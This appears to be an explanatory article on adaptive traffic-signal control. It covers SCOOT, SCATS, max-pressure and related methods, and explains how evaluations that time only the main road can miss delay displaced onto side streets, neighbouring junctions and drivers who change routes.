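# Adaptive traffic signals and displaced costs: what the record shows about evaluating deployed AI systems

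## How adaptive traffic signals work and what they are judged on

Adaptive signal control automatically adjusts traffic-signal timing in response to measured traffic. Detectors in or above the road register vehicles, a computer works out which approaches need more green time, and the signals change their timing within seconds or minutes. The usual alternative is a timed plan, in which an engineer sets the timings in advance for each time of day, using past traffic counts. Australian and British engineers developed the two best-known adaptive systems, SCATS and SCOOT, in the early 1980s. *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (Stevanovic, 2010) surveyed 45 agencies that run adaptive systems. Their main reason for installing one was that traffic fluctuates over the day and the week, which a timed plan handles poorly.

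Suppose a main road crosses five smaller streets, with a signal at each crossing, and the city replaces its timed plan with an adaptive system. Drivers on the main road now cover the whole stretch in 30 seconds less, but drivers on the crossing streets wait 10 seconds longer. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is common because a junction cannot give green to both roads at once. Whether drivers save time overall depends on how many use each road, and the city can know the answer only if someone has timed the drivers on the crossing streets.

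### Cycle, split and offset

The cycle is the time a junction takes to run through all its signals once. The split is the division of that time among movements, a movement being one stream of traffic such as the northbound left turn. The offset is the difference in start time between neighbouring junctions, which produces the "green wave" that lets a driver meet one green after another. *Green Wave as an Integral Part for the Optimization of Traffic* (Talluri, Stang and Weidl, 2025) gives the basic rule that the offset equals the distance between two junctions divided by the expected speed. For junctions 400 metres apart and traffic at 50 km/h, the second signal should turn green about 29 seconds after the first. This rule works for only one direction, and an offset that suits northbound cars may stop southbound ones, so engineers use optimization methods to find a compromise.

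The signals in a green wave must also share a cycle length, since their offsets would otherwise drift. This requirement can lengthen waits on side streets, because the average wait grows with the cycle even when a street's share of green stays the same. If a side street has red for 70% of the cycle and its drivers arrive evenly, seven in ten meet a red light and wait, on average, half its length. The mean wait over all drivers is therefore 0.7 × 0.35, or 0.245 of a cycle, excluding any delay from queues. That is about 20 seconds with an 80-second cycle and 29 seconds with a 120-second cycle.

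According to the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), many public complaints about coordinated signals concern added delay, particularly waiting at a red light when nobody is using the green. Timing plans designed for the widest possible green wave can increase delay and fuel use across the network.

Timed plans usually respond to traffic to some degree. Most of the agencies Stevanovic surveyed already had detectors that could end a side-street green early when no more cars came. The National Academies' manual describes two rules for reassigning the unused seconds. If one side movement has 25 seconds and needs only 10, and a later one has 25 and needs 30, the rules give different results. Under "fixed force-offs", the later movement can use some of the spare time and gets its 30 seconds. Under "floating force-offs", it stops at 25, and all the spare time goes to the main street.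 Signals can therefore favor the main street before a city buys any adaptive system.

### How the main systems set the signals

SCOOT and SCATS both make small, regular adjustments to a coordinated network of signals. The National Academies printed the developers' descriptions of the steps with Stevanovic's survey.

SCOOT has its detectors well upstream, usually near the exit of the previous junction. From the cars that pass, it builds a profile of the traffic on its way and models the queue that will form at the stop line. It then tests small changes to the timings:

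- At each change of phase (a phase is a green period for one set of compatible movements), it considers moving the split by a few seconds.
- Once per cycle at each junction, it considers moving the offset four seconds earlier or later.
- About every five minutes, it considers changing the cycle of a whole region by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, to hold the most heavily loaded junction near 90% saturation.

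The score for each change is an index of delay and stops on every link in the region.

SCATS uses no traffic model. It mainly measures the degree of saturation, the ratio of effectively used green time to available green time. Groups of up to about ten junctions share a cycle, and one "critical" junction governs each group. SCATS lengthens or shortens the cycle to keep the busiest lane at a target saturation, typically 90%. It also adjusts the splits at the critical junction slightly each cycle to keep competing approaches equally saturated. It chooses offsets from a stored set based on the links with the most traffic. The National Academies classify this as rule-based adjustment, with no search and no objective function. SCATS is still among the most widely used systems, and Stevanovic found no hard evidence that systems that predict arrivals perform better than those that react to them.

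Products for single corridors schedule the main road first. In InSync, made by the Kansas company Rhythm Engineering, the user names the main directions and the system guarantees them green waves, which the company calls "time tunnels". One junction sets the start time of a tunnel, and its neighbours add or subtract the driving time to set their own greens. Between tunnels, each junction serves its other queues in the sequence with the least total waiting time. If the tunnels come every 90 seconds and take 10 seconds of guaranteed green, 80 seconds remain for this local scheduling.

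When no schedule can satisfy all of InSync's constraints, the software first merges some left-turn queues into the adjacent through movement, then cuts the time for the queues that have waited least. As a last resort, it considers only the tunnels, so the main-road green wave is the last constraint it gives up.

SynchroGreen, a competing product, runs inside the signal controller and adjusts cycle, split and offset to demand. Trafficware's *SynchroGreen Module* (2019), a sales brochure, lists three optimization aims: balanced service, maximum progression (the fewest stops along the road) and critical movements. The company advertises that the product accounts for side streets and pedestrians, but its headline figure is a cut of up to 40% in travel time on the main road.

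OPAC and RHODES, both from American universities, take a different approach called rolling-horizon optimization. OPAC looks ahead over a window of a minute or two. It uses arrivals measured by upstream detectors for the first part of the window and arrivals predicted by a model for the rest. It computes the best switching times for the whole window, carries out only the first part, then moves the window forward and computes again with fresh data. It minimizes a weighted sum of delay and stops at the junction, using weights the user sets. Giving more weight to delay tends to shorten the cycle, while giving more weight to stops tends to lengthen it, which by the arithmetic above is worse for a lightly used side street.

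RHODES does not use fixed cycles or offsets. Each junction estimates how many of its departing vehicles are heading for each neighbour and sends that neighbour the estimate, so that it can plan its greens to minimize delay. The junctions coordinate through these forecasts, so inaccurate forecasts limit how well they coordinate. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* that forecasts of demand and turning movements become less reliable as they look further ahead or cover a larger network. This is one reason for the interest in max-pressure control, in which each junction compares only the queues immediately before and after it.

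Researchers have also trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from a numerical reward. Talluri and colleagues describe a controller that receives a state (queue lengths, speeds, waiting times), takes an action (which phase to show, and for how long) and gets a reward, which may be based on throughput, waiting time, cumulative delay or queue length. Over many simulated hours, it learns which actions bring the most reward. A language model can also act as the controller if software gives it the queues as text and uses its answer to set the next phase. In 2025 Talluri and colleagues still called real-world deployment of reinforcement learning challenging. The reward is the important design decision for displaced costs, because a controller rewarded for short queues at its own junction gains no reward by holding cars back from a crowded one downstream.

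### Whose delay counts

Engineers do not agree on one aim for a signal, and the aim they choose determines who benefits. Gettman, Fok and colleagues (2013) distinguish several objectives in *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Under "smooth flow", engineers try to bring stops on the main route as close to zero as possible. Under "access equity", they try to give every movement a reasonable share of green time. They check this by measuring how fully each movement uses its green time and how long its queue grows. Most suburban agencies want some balance of the two objectives.

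Even minimizing delay can hurt some drivers. In an example from FHWA guidance, one street has 1,000 cars an hour coming from each direction, while the crossing street has 1,000 from one direction and 100 from the other. Minimizing delay gives the first street nearly two-thirds of the cycle. The busy approach on the crossing street gets only about a third and may jam, though it carries as many cars as either approach on the first street.

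Some designers write the choice into the software. ACS Lite, a low-cost system that FHWA commissioned, normally evens out saturation among phases, but agencies almost always use an option that gives spare green to the main street. Its developers also describe what happens when a side movement has more traffic than any split can clear, as at a shopping centre exit in December. The software will cut another phase's green below the engineer's original setting only while that phase stays under 95% saturation, or 90% if it serves the main street. These limits keep traffic moving on the main road while shoppers continue to queue in the car park.

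UTOPIA, an Italian system, uses a broader calculation. Each junction recomputes its timings every three seconds to minimize a score that can include the delay departing vehicles will meet at the next junction. When that delay is included, sending cars into a queue worsens the junction's own score.

SCOOT optimizes signal timing using delay and stops on every link in its region, but a city may evaluate its SCOOT installation by driving a test car up and down one road. Such studies are the norm. In their literature review, Gettman and colleagues found that travel time along a route was the most common measure, and that many studies reported only end-to-end travel time on the main road. Few looked at drivers who joined or left partway. Studies typically used between 2 and 15 test drives in each direction.

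Most of these studies included only a little side-street data. Observers stood at the junction, counted queues and estimated delays, which is too expensive to continue for long. In one evaluation in Seminole County, Florida, the survey period was 30 minutes. FHWA's reviewers considered such methods sound but the survey periods too short. Even if observers find no serious congestion on a side street during a half-hour count, the signals could still be delaying each car by a few extra seconds, all day, at every crossing.

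### Counting the whole cost

A *local metric* is a measure used to optimize or judge a system that covers only some of the people the system affects. Travel time on the main road is the standard example. A *displaced cost* is a cost that the system moves to people, places or times outside its local metric. The *evaluation boundary* is the set of people, places, times and outcomes that an evaluation counts. In the opening example, the extra 10 seconds on the crossing streets fall outside the boundary if the evaluators time only the main road, but are added to the total like any other delay if they time the crossing streets too.

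The sum itself is simple. For the movements $m$ inside the boundary, total delay over a period is

$$D = \sum_m q_m d_m$$

where $q_m$ is the number of vehicles that make movement $m$ and $d_m$ is their average delay. With delay in seconds, dividing by 3,600 gives vehicle-hours. As long as traffic volumes stay the same, the effect of a new system is the sum of $q_m$ times the change in $d_m$. Some evaluators already do half of this: the FHWA review describes Californian studies that multiply average travel time on the main route by the volume at that time of day. Extending the calculation to every movement takes more counting but no new theory.

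In the opening example, if 1,200 vehicles an hour use the main road and each saves 30 seconds, the gain is 10 vehicle-hours for every hour of operation. If each of the five crossing streets carries 500 vehicles an hour and each vehicle loses 10 seconds, the loss is 6.9 vehicle-hours, which leaves a net saving of 3.1. If each crossing street carries 900 vehicles an hour instead, the loss is 12.5 vehicle-hours, and total delay rises by 2.5. A study of the main road alone would show the same 30-second improvement in both cases. The break-even point is 720 vehicles an hour on each crossing street, which cannot be calculated from main-road data.

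The formula counts a full bus as one vehicle and includes pedestrians only if somebody adds their crossings as movements. It gives ten extra seconds for each of thirty drivers the same weight as five extra minutes for one driver, although that driver would probably consider the longer delay worse.

A cost can go to four places:

- Side streets lose when their green shrinks or a longer cycle lengthens their red.
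- Neighbouring junctions lose when one junction releases vehicles faster than the next can clear them, and in the worst case the queue fills the road and blocks the junction behind it, which engineers call spillback.
- Other road users lose when time saved for cars comes from longer waits for people on foot, on bicycles or in buses.
- Later periods lose when a queue outlasts the hours of the count, or when a faster road attracts additional travel, known as induced traffic.

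Cities sometimes displace costs on purpose, so a displaced cost is not necessarily a sign of failure. SCOOT, for example, has a function called gating, a form of perimeter control that reduces green time on roads leading into a congested area so that traffic inside keeps moving. Drivers are deliberately made to wait at the edge. If this saves more time inside the area than it adds outside, total delay falls. One can still object that the wrong people bear the delay, and the net saving does not settle whether that is fair.

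When adaptive signals move delay from the main road to the crossing streets, the local metric can improve by the same amount whether the city gains or loses time overall. In the example with 900 vehicles on each crossing street, the test car records an improvement on the main road, but the city as a whole loses time. Distinguishing this net loss from a net gain requires measuring delay over a wider area.

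A system can also fail on its own metric. RHODES needs a long detector at the stop line because a short one can register a queue that is moving off as an empty road. Software that minimizes delay could then cut off a green that drivers still need. That time is lost, and recovering it takes a better detector; more counting on side streets would not help. A slower trip on the main road is not enough to diagnose this failure, because a test car will also record one if the system has taken green from the main road to relieve overloaded crossings, even where total delay has fallen.

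## Theory: when a local gain raises total delay

Cutting the wait on one road can raise total delay if the road that loses green time has little spare capacity, if cars reach the next junction faster than it can let them through, or if drivers change their routes and overload another road. Conversely, making some drivers wait can reduce total delay.

### Competition for green time

In 1958 F. V. Webster, of Britain's Road Research Laboratory, published what became the standard formula for average delay at a traffic signal. Its main term assumes that cars arrive at an even rate:

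$$d = \frac{C\,(1 - g/C)^2}{2\,(1 - q/s)}$$

Here $C$ is the cycle length, $g$ the green time for the approach, $q$ the rate at which cars arrive, and $s$ the saturation flow, the rate at which a queue moves off on green. The red share of the cycle, $1 - g/C$, is squared because a longer red stops more cars and delays each of them longer. The denominator accounts for the time a queue takes to clear after the light turns green.

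A hypothetical junction has a 90-second cycle, of which 6 seconds go to changeovers. On the side street, 360 vehicles an hour arrive at a single lane with a saturation flow of 1,800 an hour. On the main street, 1,440 vehicles an hour arrive at two lanes with a combined saturation flow of 3,600. If the side street gets 30 seconds of green and the main street gets 54, the average delay is 25 seconds on the side street and 12 seconds on the main street.

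An engineer now moves 6 seconds of green to the main street. Side-street delay rises to about 30 seconds and main-street delay falls to about 8. Each hour, side-street drivers lose 0.5 vehicle-hours and main-street drivers save 1.5, so total delay falls from 7.3 to 6.4 vehicle-hours. By this formula, further transfers would keep lowering the total until the side street had only 18 seconds of green, just enough to let its 360 cars through.

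That is too optimistic, because real arrivals are uneven. Some cycles bring more cars than average, and on a street with little spare green the leftover queue carries over into the next cycle. Webster's formula has another term for this random delay, which Smith and Mounce (2011), in *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*, use in their own analysis. If $c = sg/C$ is the capacity of the approach, the term is

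$$d_r = \frac{q}{2c\,(c - q)}$$

Webster also multiplied the whole formula by 0.9, which does not change which of two timings is better. Delay grows without limit as the spare capacity, $c - q$, approaches zero.

Taking 6 seconds of green from the side street cuts its capacity from 600 vehicles an hour to 480. The table includes random delay for both streets, and only the side-street flow increases.

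| Side-street flow (vehicles/h) | Side-street delay before (s) | Side-street delay after (s) | Side-street loss (vehicle-hours per hour) | Main-street gain (vehicle-hours per hour) | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 29.5 | 41.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| 390 | 31.1 | 47.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | about 0 |
| 420 | 33.1 | 57.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | +1.2 |
| 450 | 35.7 | 88.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 | +4.9 |

The break-even flow is about 388 vehicles an hour, only 28 more than in the original example. At that flow the side street is using 81% of its reduced capacity, so it would not look overloaded to an observer.

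Above 480 vehicles an hour, the formula no longer applies because the side-street queue keeps growing. At 540 an hour, which the old timing could handle, the queue grows by 60 cars every hour. This growth alone adds 30 vehicle-hours of delay in the first hour, and the 60 cars are still waiting at the end of that hour.

The exact break-even point is unreliable because the random term assumes that cars arrive independently and that the flow lasts long enough for the queue to reach its long-run average. Cars released by a nearby signal arrive in bunches, and a 15-minute peak near capacity causes less delay than the formula predicts. Even without these assumptions, losing a few seconds of green adds little delay on a street with spare capacity and a great deal on one that is nearly full.

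### Spillback

A junction that releases cars faster may only send them to a queue at the next one. As long as the road between the two has room, total delay changes very little, because the cars wait at the second signal instead of the first.

The problem begins when the road between the junctions fills. Suppose they are 200 metres apart, with one lane between them. Al Asif and colleagues simulated 5-metre vehicles and found a saturation flow of 1,764 vehicles an hour for a lane going straight ahead. With 2.5 metres between stopped cars, the road holds about 27. If this traffic gets green for half the cycle at the first junction and 40% at the next, the first can release 882 cars an hour but the second can discharge only 706. The surplus of 176 cars an hour fills the road in about nine minutes.

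The road can also fill within a single cycle. If the first signal is green while the second is red, roughly one car enters every two seconds, and the road is full after 55 seconds. This is one reason offsets matter even where both junctions have enough capacity over the hour.

Once the road is full, the first junction can release cars only as fast as the second discharges them. That takes a green light for 40% of the cycle, but the signal still stays green for 50%. In a 90-second cycle, 9 seconds of green are wasted because the road ahead is full. If the crossing street has a queue, those 9 seconds could have released about four of its cars each cycle, or 176 an hour. The blocked lane also holds up drivers who want to turn off elsewhere, and if cars stop inside the junction, the crossing traffic cannot move even on green. At this stage total delay rises because the network wastes capacity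 that waiting drivers could have used.

### When drivers change their routes

The examples so far keep each road's traffic fixed. In practice, signal timings affect delays, delays affect which routes drivers choose, and those choices determine the traffic counts that engineers use to set the timings. Smith, Liu and Mounce (*Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, 2015) credit R. E. Allsop as one of the first to argue, in 1974, for modelling signals and routes together.

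An obvious way to handle the loop is to count the traffic, optimize the signals for those counts, wait for drivers to settle into new routes, and repeat. In 1981 T. J. Dickson gave a simple counterexample in which this procedure raises total travel cost. Each round's timings are correct for the traffic counted, but drivers then respond to them, and the final result can be worse than the starting point.

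The problem also appears with modern optimizers. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*, simulated 60 days of traffic in downtown Denver, with 28 adjustable junctions and travellers who could change route or decide not to drive. One method searched for the best timings for the current demand. Repeating the search every 15 days made traffic worse and less stable than searching once and keeping the result, though both beat the original plan. The researchers' own method, which makes small daily adjustments, did best. It is designed to find timings that suit the traffic they produce. These may not be the best possible timings, because others might attract traffic that the network could serve better.

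#### How responsive signals can reduce capacity

Michael Smith, a mathematician at the University of York, identified a more serious problem in work that began in 1979. According to *Improved Traffic Operations through Real-Time Data Collection and Control* (Boyles and Levin, 2016), he showed that Webster's method of setting signals can significantly reduce a network's capacity when drivers choose their own routes.

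A two-route example with invented figures shows how a local gain can raise total delay. Each hour, 2,400 drivers enter a town by either a short street or a bypass, which meet at a signal. The short street has one lane and a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour. The bypass has two lanes and a saturation flow of 3,600, but takes a minute longer. If all the drivers took the bypass and it had all the green time, they would all get through.

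Webster's rule allocates green in proportion to each road's flow divided by its saturation flow, which keeps the two roads equally saturated. SCATS pursues a similar aim at its critical junctions. Ignoring changeover time, the system develops as follows:

- With 600 drivers on the street and 1,800 on the bypass, the street gets 40% of the green. The junction can pass 2,880 cars an hour. With a 90-second cycle, street drivers wait about 18 seconds longer at the signal, but their route is a minute shorter, so more drivers switch to it.
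- With 1,200 on each route, the street gets two-thirds of the green. Capacity has fallen to 2,400, exactly equal to demand.
- With 1,800 on the street and 600 on the bypass, capacity is about 2,060, and queues grow on both roads.

The signal keeps both roads equally overloaded, so delay grows at the same rate on each. The street therefore remains quicker, and growing queues do not send drivers back to the bypass. If all the drivers switch to the street, capacity falls to 1,800 cars an hour and the queue grows by 600 cars an hour. The junction can then no longer handle a demand well below its potential capacity, even though every driver has chosen the faster route and the signal has adjusted to the traffic.

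Even identical routes can cause trouble. Smith and Mounce analysed two routes with the same length and the same saturation flow $s$, again with a signal that keeps them equally saturated. Driving time on each route rises with its traffic, which encourages drivers to spread out. Delay at the signal has the opposite effect, because a busier route gets more green and its drivers wait less. An even split is stable only while total traffic stays below

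$$T = s - \frac{4B}{As}$$

where $A$ is the extra driving time for each additional unit of flow and $B$ is 9/20 in Webster's formula. Above this level, a slight imbalance grows until nearly everyone is on one route.

For instance, suppose $s$ is 30 vehicles a minute and each additional vehicle a minute adds 0.02 minutes of driving time. The threshold is then 27 vehicles a minute, or 90% of saturation. At 28 a minute, congestion and signal delay add 42 seconds to each driver's trip under an even split and 46 seconds when everyone uses one route. Every driver is better off under the even split, but traffic gradually moves away from it as drivers change routes and the signals adjust.

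#### Smith's P0 policy

Smith's solution was a different rule for sharing green time, called P0. The controller calculates a pressure for each stage $k$, a stage being a set of approaches that have green together:

$$P_k = \sum_{i \in k} s_i b_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the saturation flow of approach $i$ and $b_i$ is the average delay at its signal. The controller moves green time from stages with low pressure to stages with high pressure until the pressures balance. Because the formula includes saturation flow, a wide road gets more green time than a narrow one with the same delay. This draws drivers towards roads with the capacity to carry them.

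In the example of the short street and the bypass, the pressures balance when the wait on the street is twice the wait on the bypass. Drivers stop switching when the wait on the street is one minute longer, because the extra wait cancels out the street's shorter driving time. Both conditions hold with a two-minute wait on the street and a one-minute wait on the bypass. The junction then passes all 2,400 cars an hour, with steady queues of about 40 on the street and 20 on the bypass. If demand rises towards 3,600, P0 can still serve it by shifting green to the bypass.

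P0 preserves the network's capacity here, but it does not minimize delay. If the signal kept the bypass green, every driver would arrive a minute earlier than under P0.

Smith and colleagues prove that P0 keeps travel costs bounded while drivers move gradually to cheaper routes and the controller shifts green time to stages under more pressure. The proof requires constant demand that the network can serve, and a delay function that rises without limit as an approach nears saturation. It does not model queues explicitly. The researchers expect the result to extend to some cases of varying demand but leave this to later work. *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* (2019) describes two simple networks in which P0 fails to get as many cars through as possible when demand exceeds capacity.

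Boyles and Levin describe a network that defeats any controller relying on local queues or delays, including their version of P0. A single road carries 1,800 vehicles an hour to a fork, where two roads lead to the same signal. One can take 2,400 vehicles an hour; the other is 10 seconds quicker but can take only 1,200. The signal has enough capacity to prevent a queue on either, so every driver chooses the quicker road. That road can't take them all, so a queue forms before the fork and grows by 600 vehicles an hour. The controller doesn't detect this queue because it doesn't measure the road before the fork.

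A timed plan can prevent this queue by giving the quicker road a longer red. If the extra wait exceeds 10 seconds, drivers choose the road with more capacity and nobody queues at the fork. The signal has to impose a delay that looks unnecessary when only its junction is considered.

### Holding drivers back on purpose

Perimeter control applies the same idea to a whole district. It relies on a curve, called the macroscopic fundamental diagram, that relates the number of vehicles in an area to the rate at which they complete their trips. In a nearly empty area, more cars mean more completed trips. Beyond a critical number, queues block junctions, so the completion rate falls as more cars enter. Al Asif and colleagues reproduce one such curve from field measurements of a city network.

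Suppose a town centre works best with 1,000 cars inside, when 6,000 an hour complete their trips. With 1,500 inside, only 4,500 an hour do. Cars arrive at 6,000 an hour. If signals at the edge keep 500 of the 1,500 waiting outside and admit cars only as space appears, 6,000 leave every hour and the total inside or waiting stays at 1,500. If the signals let every car in, arrivals exceed departures by 1,500 an hour. After ten minutes the centre holds 250 more cars, and the completion rate has fallen further.

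At these rates, a driver who waits at the edge spends about five minutes there and ten inside. Without the restriction, the trip through the centre takes at least 20 minutes, so in this example even the drivers held at the edge save time. This won't always happen, and drivers who start inside the area benefit without having to wait.

Holding cars back helps only if the area would otherwise exceed its critical number. Below that number, holding them back delays drivers at the edge and lowers the completion rate inside. The waiting cars also take up road space. At 7.5 metres each, 500 cars occupy 3.75 kilometres of lane, or 375 metres on each of ten entry lanes. That is enough to block other junctions in many cities, so drivers who are not going to the centre could get caught in the queue.

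A common control rule adjusts the permitted inflow $u$ at regular intervals:

$$u(t) = u(t-1) - K_P\,[n(t) - n(t-1)] - K_I\,[n(t) - \hat n]$$

Here $n$ is the number of vehicles inside, $\hat n$ is the target, and $K_P$ and $K_I$ determine how strongly the controller reacts. The controller admits fewer vehicles when the number inside is rising or already above the target. The signals need not all be at the edge. *Data-driven generalized perimeter control* (Rimoldi, Cenedese and colleagues, 2026) uses signals throughout a simulated Zürich.

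Perimeter control looks bad if an evaluation covers only the entry roads, while measuring only the centre overstates its benefit.

### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control is the main evidence that traffic signals can protect the network as a whole without a central computer, though the examples of spillback and route choice might suggest otherwise. Each junction follows its own rule using only nearby queues, and under certain assumptions the network can still serve every demand that it could serve under any other control.

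Researchers adapted the rule from a 1992 method for sending data through radio networks. Pravin Varaiya published one of the main versions for traffic signals in 2013. For a movement from road $l$ to road $m$, the controller first calculates a weight:

$$w(l,m) = x(l,m) - \sum_p r(m,p)\,x(m,p)$$

The first term, $x(l,m)$, is the number of cars waiting to make the movement. The sum is the queue they would join on the next road: each $x(m,p)$ is the number of cars there waiting to continue to road $p$, and $r(m,p)$ is the share of traffic that takes that turn. The pressure of a phase $\phi$ is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the saturation flow $c$ of its movement:

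$$P_\phi = \sum_{(l,m) \in \phi} c(l,m)\,w(l,m)$$

At each step, the junction gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

Suppose 20 cars are waiting on a main street and 8 on a side street, and the two movements have equal saturation flows. On the next stretch of the main street, 10 cars are waiting to turn left, 20 to go straight on and 10 to turn right. If 30% of traffic turns left, 40% goes straight and 30% turns right, the expected queue ahead is 3 + 8 + 3 = 14, so the main street has a weight of 20 − 14 = 6. The road beyond the side street is empty, so the side street has a weight of 8 and gets the green. A controller that served the longest queue would have given the main street the green and sent more cars into congestion.

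#### Why the rule keeps queues bounded

Varaiya proved that max-pressure control keeps the long-run average queue finite for every feasible demand, a property called maximum stability. A demand is feasible if some mix of signal phases gives every movement more capacity than its average flow. The controller does not need to know the demand in advance.

The proof measures congestion by the sum of the squares of all queue lengths. Moving one car out of the main-street queue reduces that queue's square from 400 to 361, a fall of 39. The car then joins one of the queues ahead, which raises the sum by 29 on average, so the net reduction is 10. Moving a car out of the side-street queue reduces that queue's square from 64 to 49 and creates a queue of one on the next road, a net reduction of 14. Apart from a small constant, the net reduction is twice the weight, so choosing the phase with the highest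 pressure comes close to reducing the sum of squares as fast as possible.

If $X$ stands for all the queues, Varaiya's argument leads to

$$E\big[\,|X(t+1)|^2 - |X(t)|^2 \,\big|\, X(t)\big] \le k - \varepsilon\,|X(t)|$$

with positive constants $k$ and $\varepsilon$. When queues are short, random arrivals may lengthen them. When they are long, the right-hand side is negative, so congestion tends to fall. Averaged over a long period, the expected size of the queues is at most $k/\varepsilon$.

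A finite queue can still be very long. As demand approaches capacity, $\varepsilon$ approaches zero and the bound grows. The theorem also does not rule out long waits on individual streets. A few cars on a minor road may wait through many decisions because their pressure stays low. Some later versions set a maximum time between greens for each phase, and others factor in how long cars have already waited.

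#### Queues need space

The proof assumes that a road can hold any number of cars. Real roads fill up, so the original rule can keep giving green to a movement whose exit is full. *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (Jean Gregoire and colleagues, 2013) shows this in a simulation. Back-pressure is another name for max-pressure. The controller kept giving green to a left turn onto a full road because the difference between the turn's queues was among the largest, while cars going straight waited at red with space ahead of them.

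The researchers' alternative accounts for how full each road is. With 10,000 vehicles, it made little difference. With 27,000, both versions of back-pressure performed about equally well, and better than a fixed cycle. With 33,000 and 39,000, the alternative did better than the original.

Al Asif and colleagues review several such corrections. The simplest divides each queue by the number of cars its road can hold, so that a movement onto a full road never has a positive weight. In light traffic this can favour short roads too much, because one extra car fills a larger share of a short road. Gregoire's team therefore used a curve that is the same for all roads when they are nearly empty and rises more steeply as they fill.

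Another version, by Li and Jabari (2019), uses the positions of cars on each road. Cars near the stop line add more to the pressure for green, while cars just beyond the junction count more heavily against it. Li and Jabari proved that this version achieves maximum stability even when roads inside the network have limited space. Their proof still assumes unlimited space for queues on the roads leading into the network, so an evaluation that omitted those roads could miss much of the delay.

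The original model also assumes a separate queue for each turn, but on many roads drivers going straight share a lane with drivers turning left. One car waiting to enter a full lane can then block everyone behind it, even when the average queue ahead is short. Lane-by-lane versions reduce this error but need more detailed data. Early versions also ignored the time lost whenever the signal changes, and later ones require a larger difference in pressure before switching.

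Researchers have also trained reinforcement-learning controllers with pressure as the reward. The proof of maximum stability does not cover these controllers, because they may not always choose the phase with the highest pressure. A controller that follows a different rule needs its own proof, even if it uses the same measurements.

#### Drivers do not keep to fixed routes

Varaiya's theorem also assumes that the share of drivers making each turn stays the same whatever the signals do. Smith and colleagues show how a slightly smoothed version of max-pressure control can fail without this assumption. In their example, four routes lead to one signal. While green, the shortest route can discharge 2 vehicles a second and the three longer routes 1 each. The longer routes get green together, but the shortest must always have at least 3/7 of the green time. With the best timing, the junction can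 pass 18/7 (about 2.57) vehicles a second.

Suppose demand is between 2 and 2.57 vehicles a second. Drivers use a longer route only if the wait on the shortest one is long enough to offset the longer route's extra travel time, so the shortest route has the longest delay. In this network, its pressure then always exceeds the combined pressure of the other three. Max-pressure control keeps shifting green towards the shortest route, which cannot carry all the traffic even with permanent green, so the queues grow without limit. P0 can serve the same demand because it balances delays multiplied by saturation flows, and the combined saturation flow of the three longer routes is higher than the shortest route's.

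Including the downstream queue in the pressure formula may increase delay when drivers choose their routes. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Smith and Mounce of two junctions and four routes, in which including downstream pressure increased delay at one junction without reducing it at the other. The reviewers caution that the analysis covers one small network under restrictive assumptions, and that ignoring downstream queues in heavy traffic may cause spillback.

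One way around the problem is to control some of the routes as well as the signals. Several methods in the review direct vehicles towards less crowded roads while setting the signals, and some of these methods have stability proofs. One proof covers a network where the controller directs only a fraction of the vehicles, provided that the controller's routing decisions do not affect that fraction. This approach may suit automated vehicles or drivers who follow navigation advice, but it does not solve the problem for drivers who ignore the advice and take the quickest road.

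Using a good local rule at more junctions does not always reduce total travel time further. The review includes a simulation of 33 junctions in which max-pressure control at all of them cut total travel time by 8.2%. Installing it at eight selected junctions cut travel time by 10.4%, and the best result, a cut of 11.4%, came from installing it at 20. The best places to install it were not necessarily the junctions with the longest queues.

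### How large the effects are

A counterexample proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Boyles and Levin followed their example of the endless queue with a simulation of downtown Austin, Texas, which has 546 junctions. The simulated vehicles were self-driving and reserved time slots at each junction, and travellers chose their own quickest routes. At full demand, total travel time was 7,816 hours under back-pressure, 8,397 under P0, 9,334 when vehicles were served in order of arrival, and 16,972 with ordinary traffic signals.

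Back-pressure did best in a setting where its stability proof does not apply, and it beat P0, the rule Smith designed for drivers who choose their routes. Boyles and Levin suggest this is because back-pressure reacted to current queues, while their version of P0 measured delays only after vehicles had left the road. In this network, back-pressure's faster response probably mattered more than the lack of a stability guarantee.

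Each of these mechanisms depends on quantities that have to be measured on a real road, because the equations don't supply them. The effect of competition over green time depends mainly on the side street's spare capacity after the change. Spillback depends on the space between junctions and the difference between the flows in and out. Route choice depends on how many drivers have an alternative and how much time they must save before they switch, while perimeter control depends on the area's critical number of vehicles. Induced traffic depends on how many people make additional trips when driving gets faster. Small errors in these quantities can matter. In the example with Webster's formula, an 8% increase in side-street traffic was enough to turn a net gain into a loss.

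## Simulation experiments

Nobody can time every driver on a real street. A test car covers one route, an observer counts one queue, and a detector registers that a car has passed but not how long its driver had waited. In a simulator, every car is a record in a program. SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator, moves each car individually by rules for following, changing lanes and giving way. It logs when the car enters and leaves the network, and how much time it loses on the way:

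$$\ell = \int \left(1 - \frac{u(t)}{\hat u}\right) dt$$

Here $u(t)$ is the car's speed and $\hat u$ is the speed limit. A car that drives at half the limit for a minute loses 30 seconds, and a stationary car loses the whole minute. The total includes losses on both main streets and side streets.

In a simulation, a researcher can also run the same evening twice, with the same cars setting off at the same times, under two kinds of signal control. A city that replaces its signals cannot observe what traffic would have been like the following month under the old ones.

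### Local and network-wide rewards

Most learned signal controllers have one agent per junction. The designer decides how much of the network each agent observes and how much of it counts towards that agent's reward. In *HALO*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a controller in which both cover the whole network. A network-level program sends every junction a summary of traffic across the city and sets targets for total waiting time and total queue length, slightly below the values it predicts. The junction agents train on a reward based on the sum of queues, waits and delays at all junctions, with a penalty when the network misses its targets.

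The researchers compared HALO with a timed plan, max-pressure control, and independent agents that do not coordinate. The table gives mean trip times in seconds. The Manhattan figures are averages over three traffic patterns.

| Network | Junctions | Timed plan | Max-pressure | Independent agents | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | 8 | 124 | 96 | 91 | 91 |
| Synthetic grid | 16 | 207 | 176 | 168 | 159 |
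| Synthetic arterial | 16 | 828 | 686 | 431 | 341 |
| Ingolstadt | 21 | 319 | 375 | 379 | 273 |
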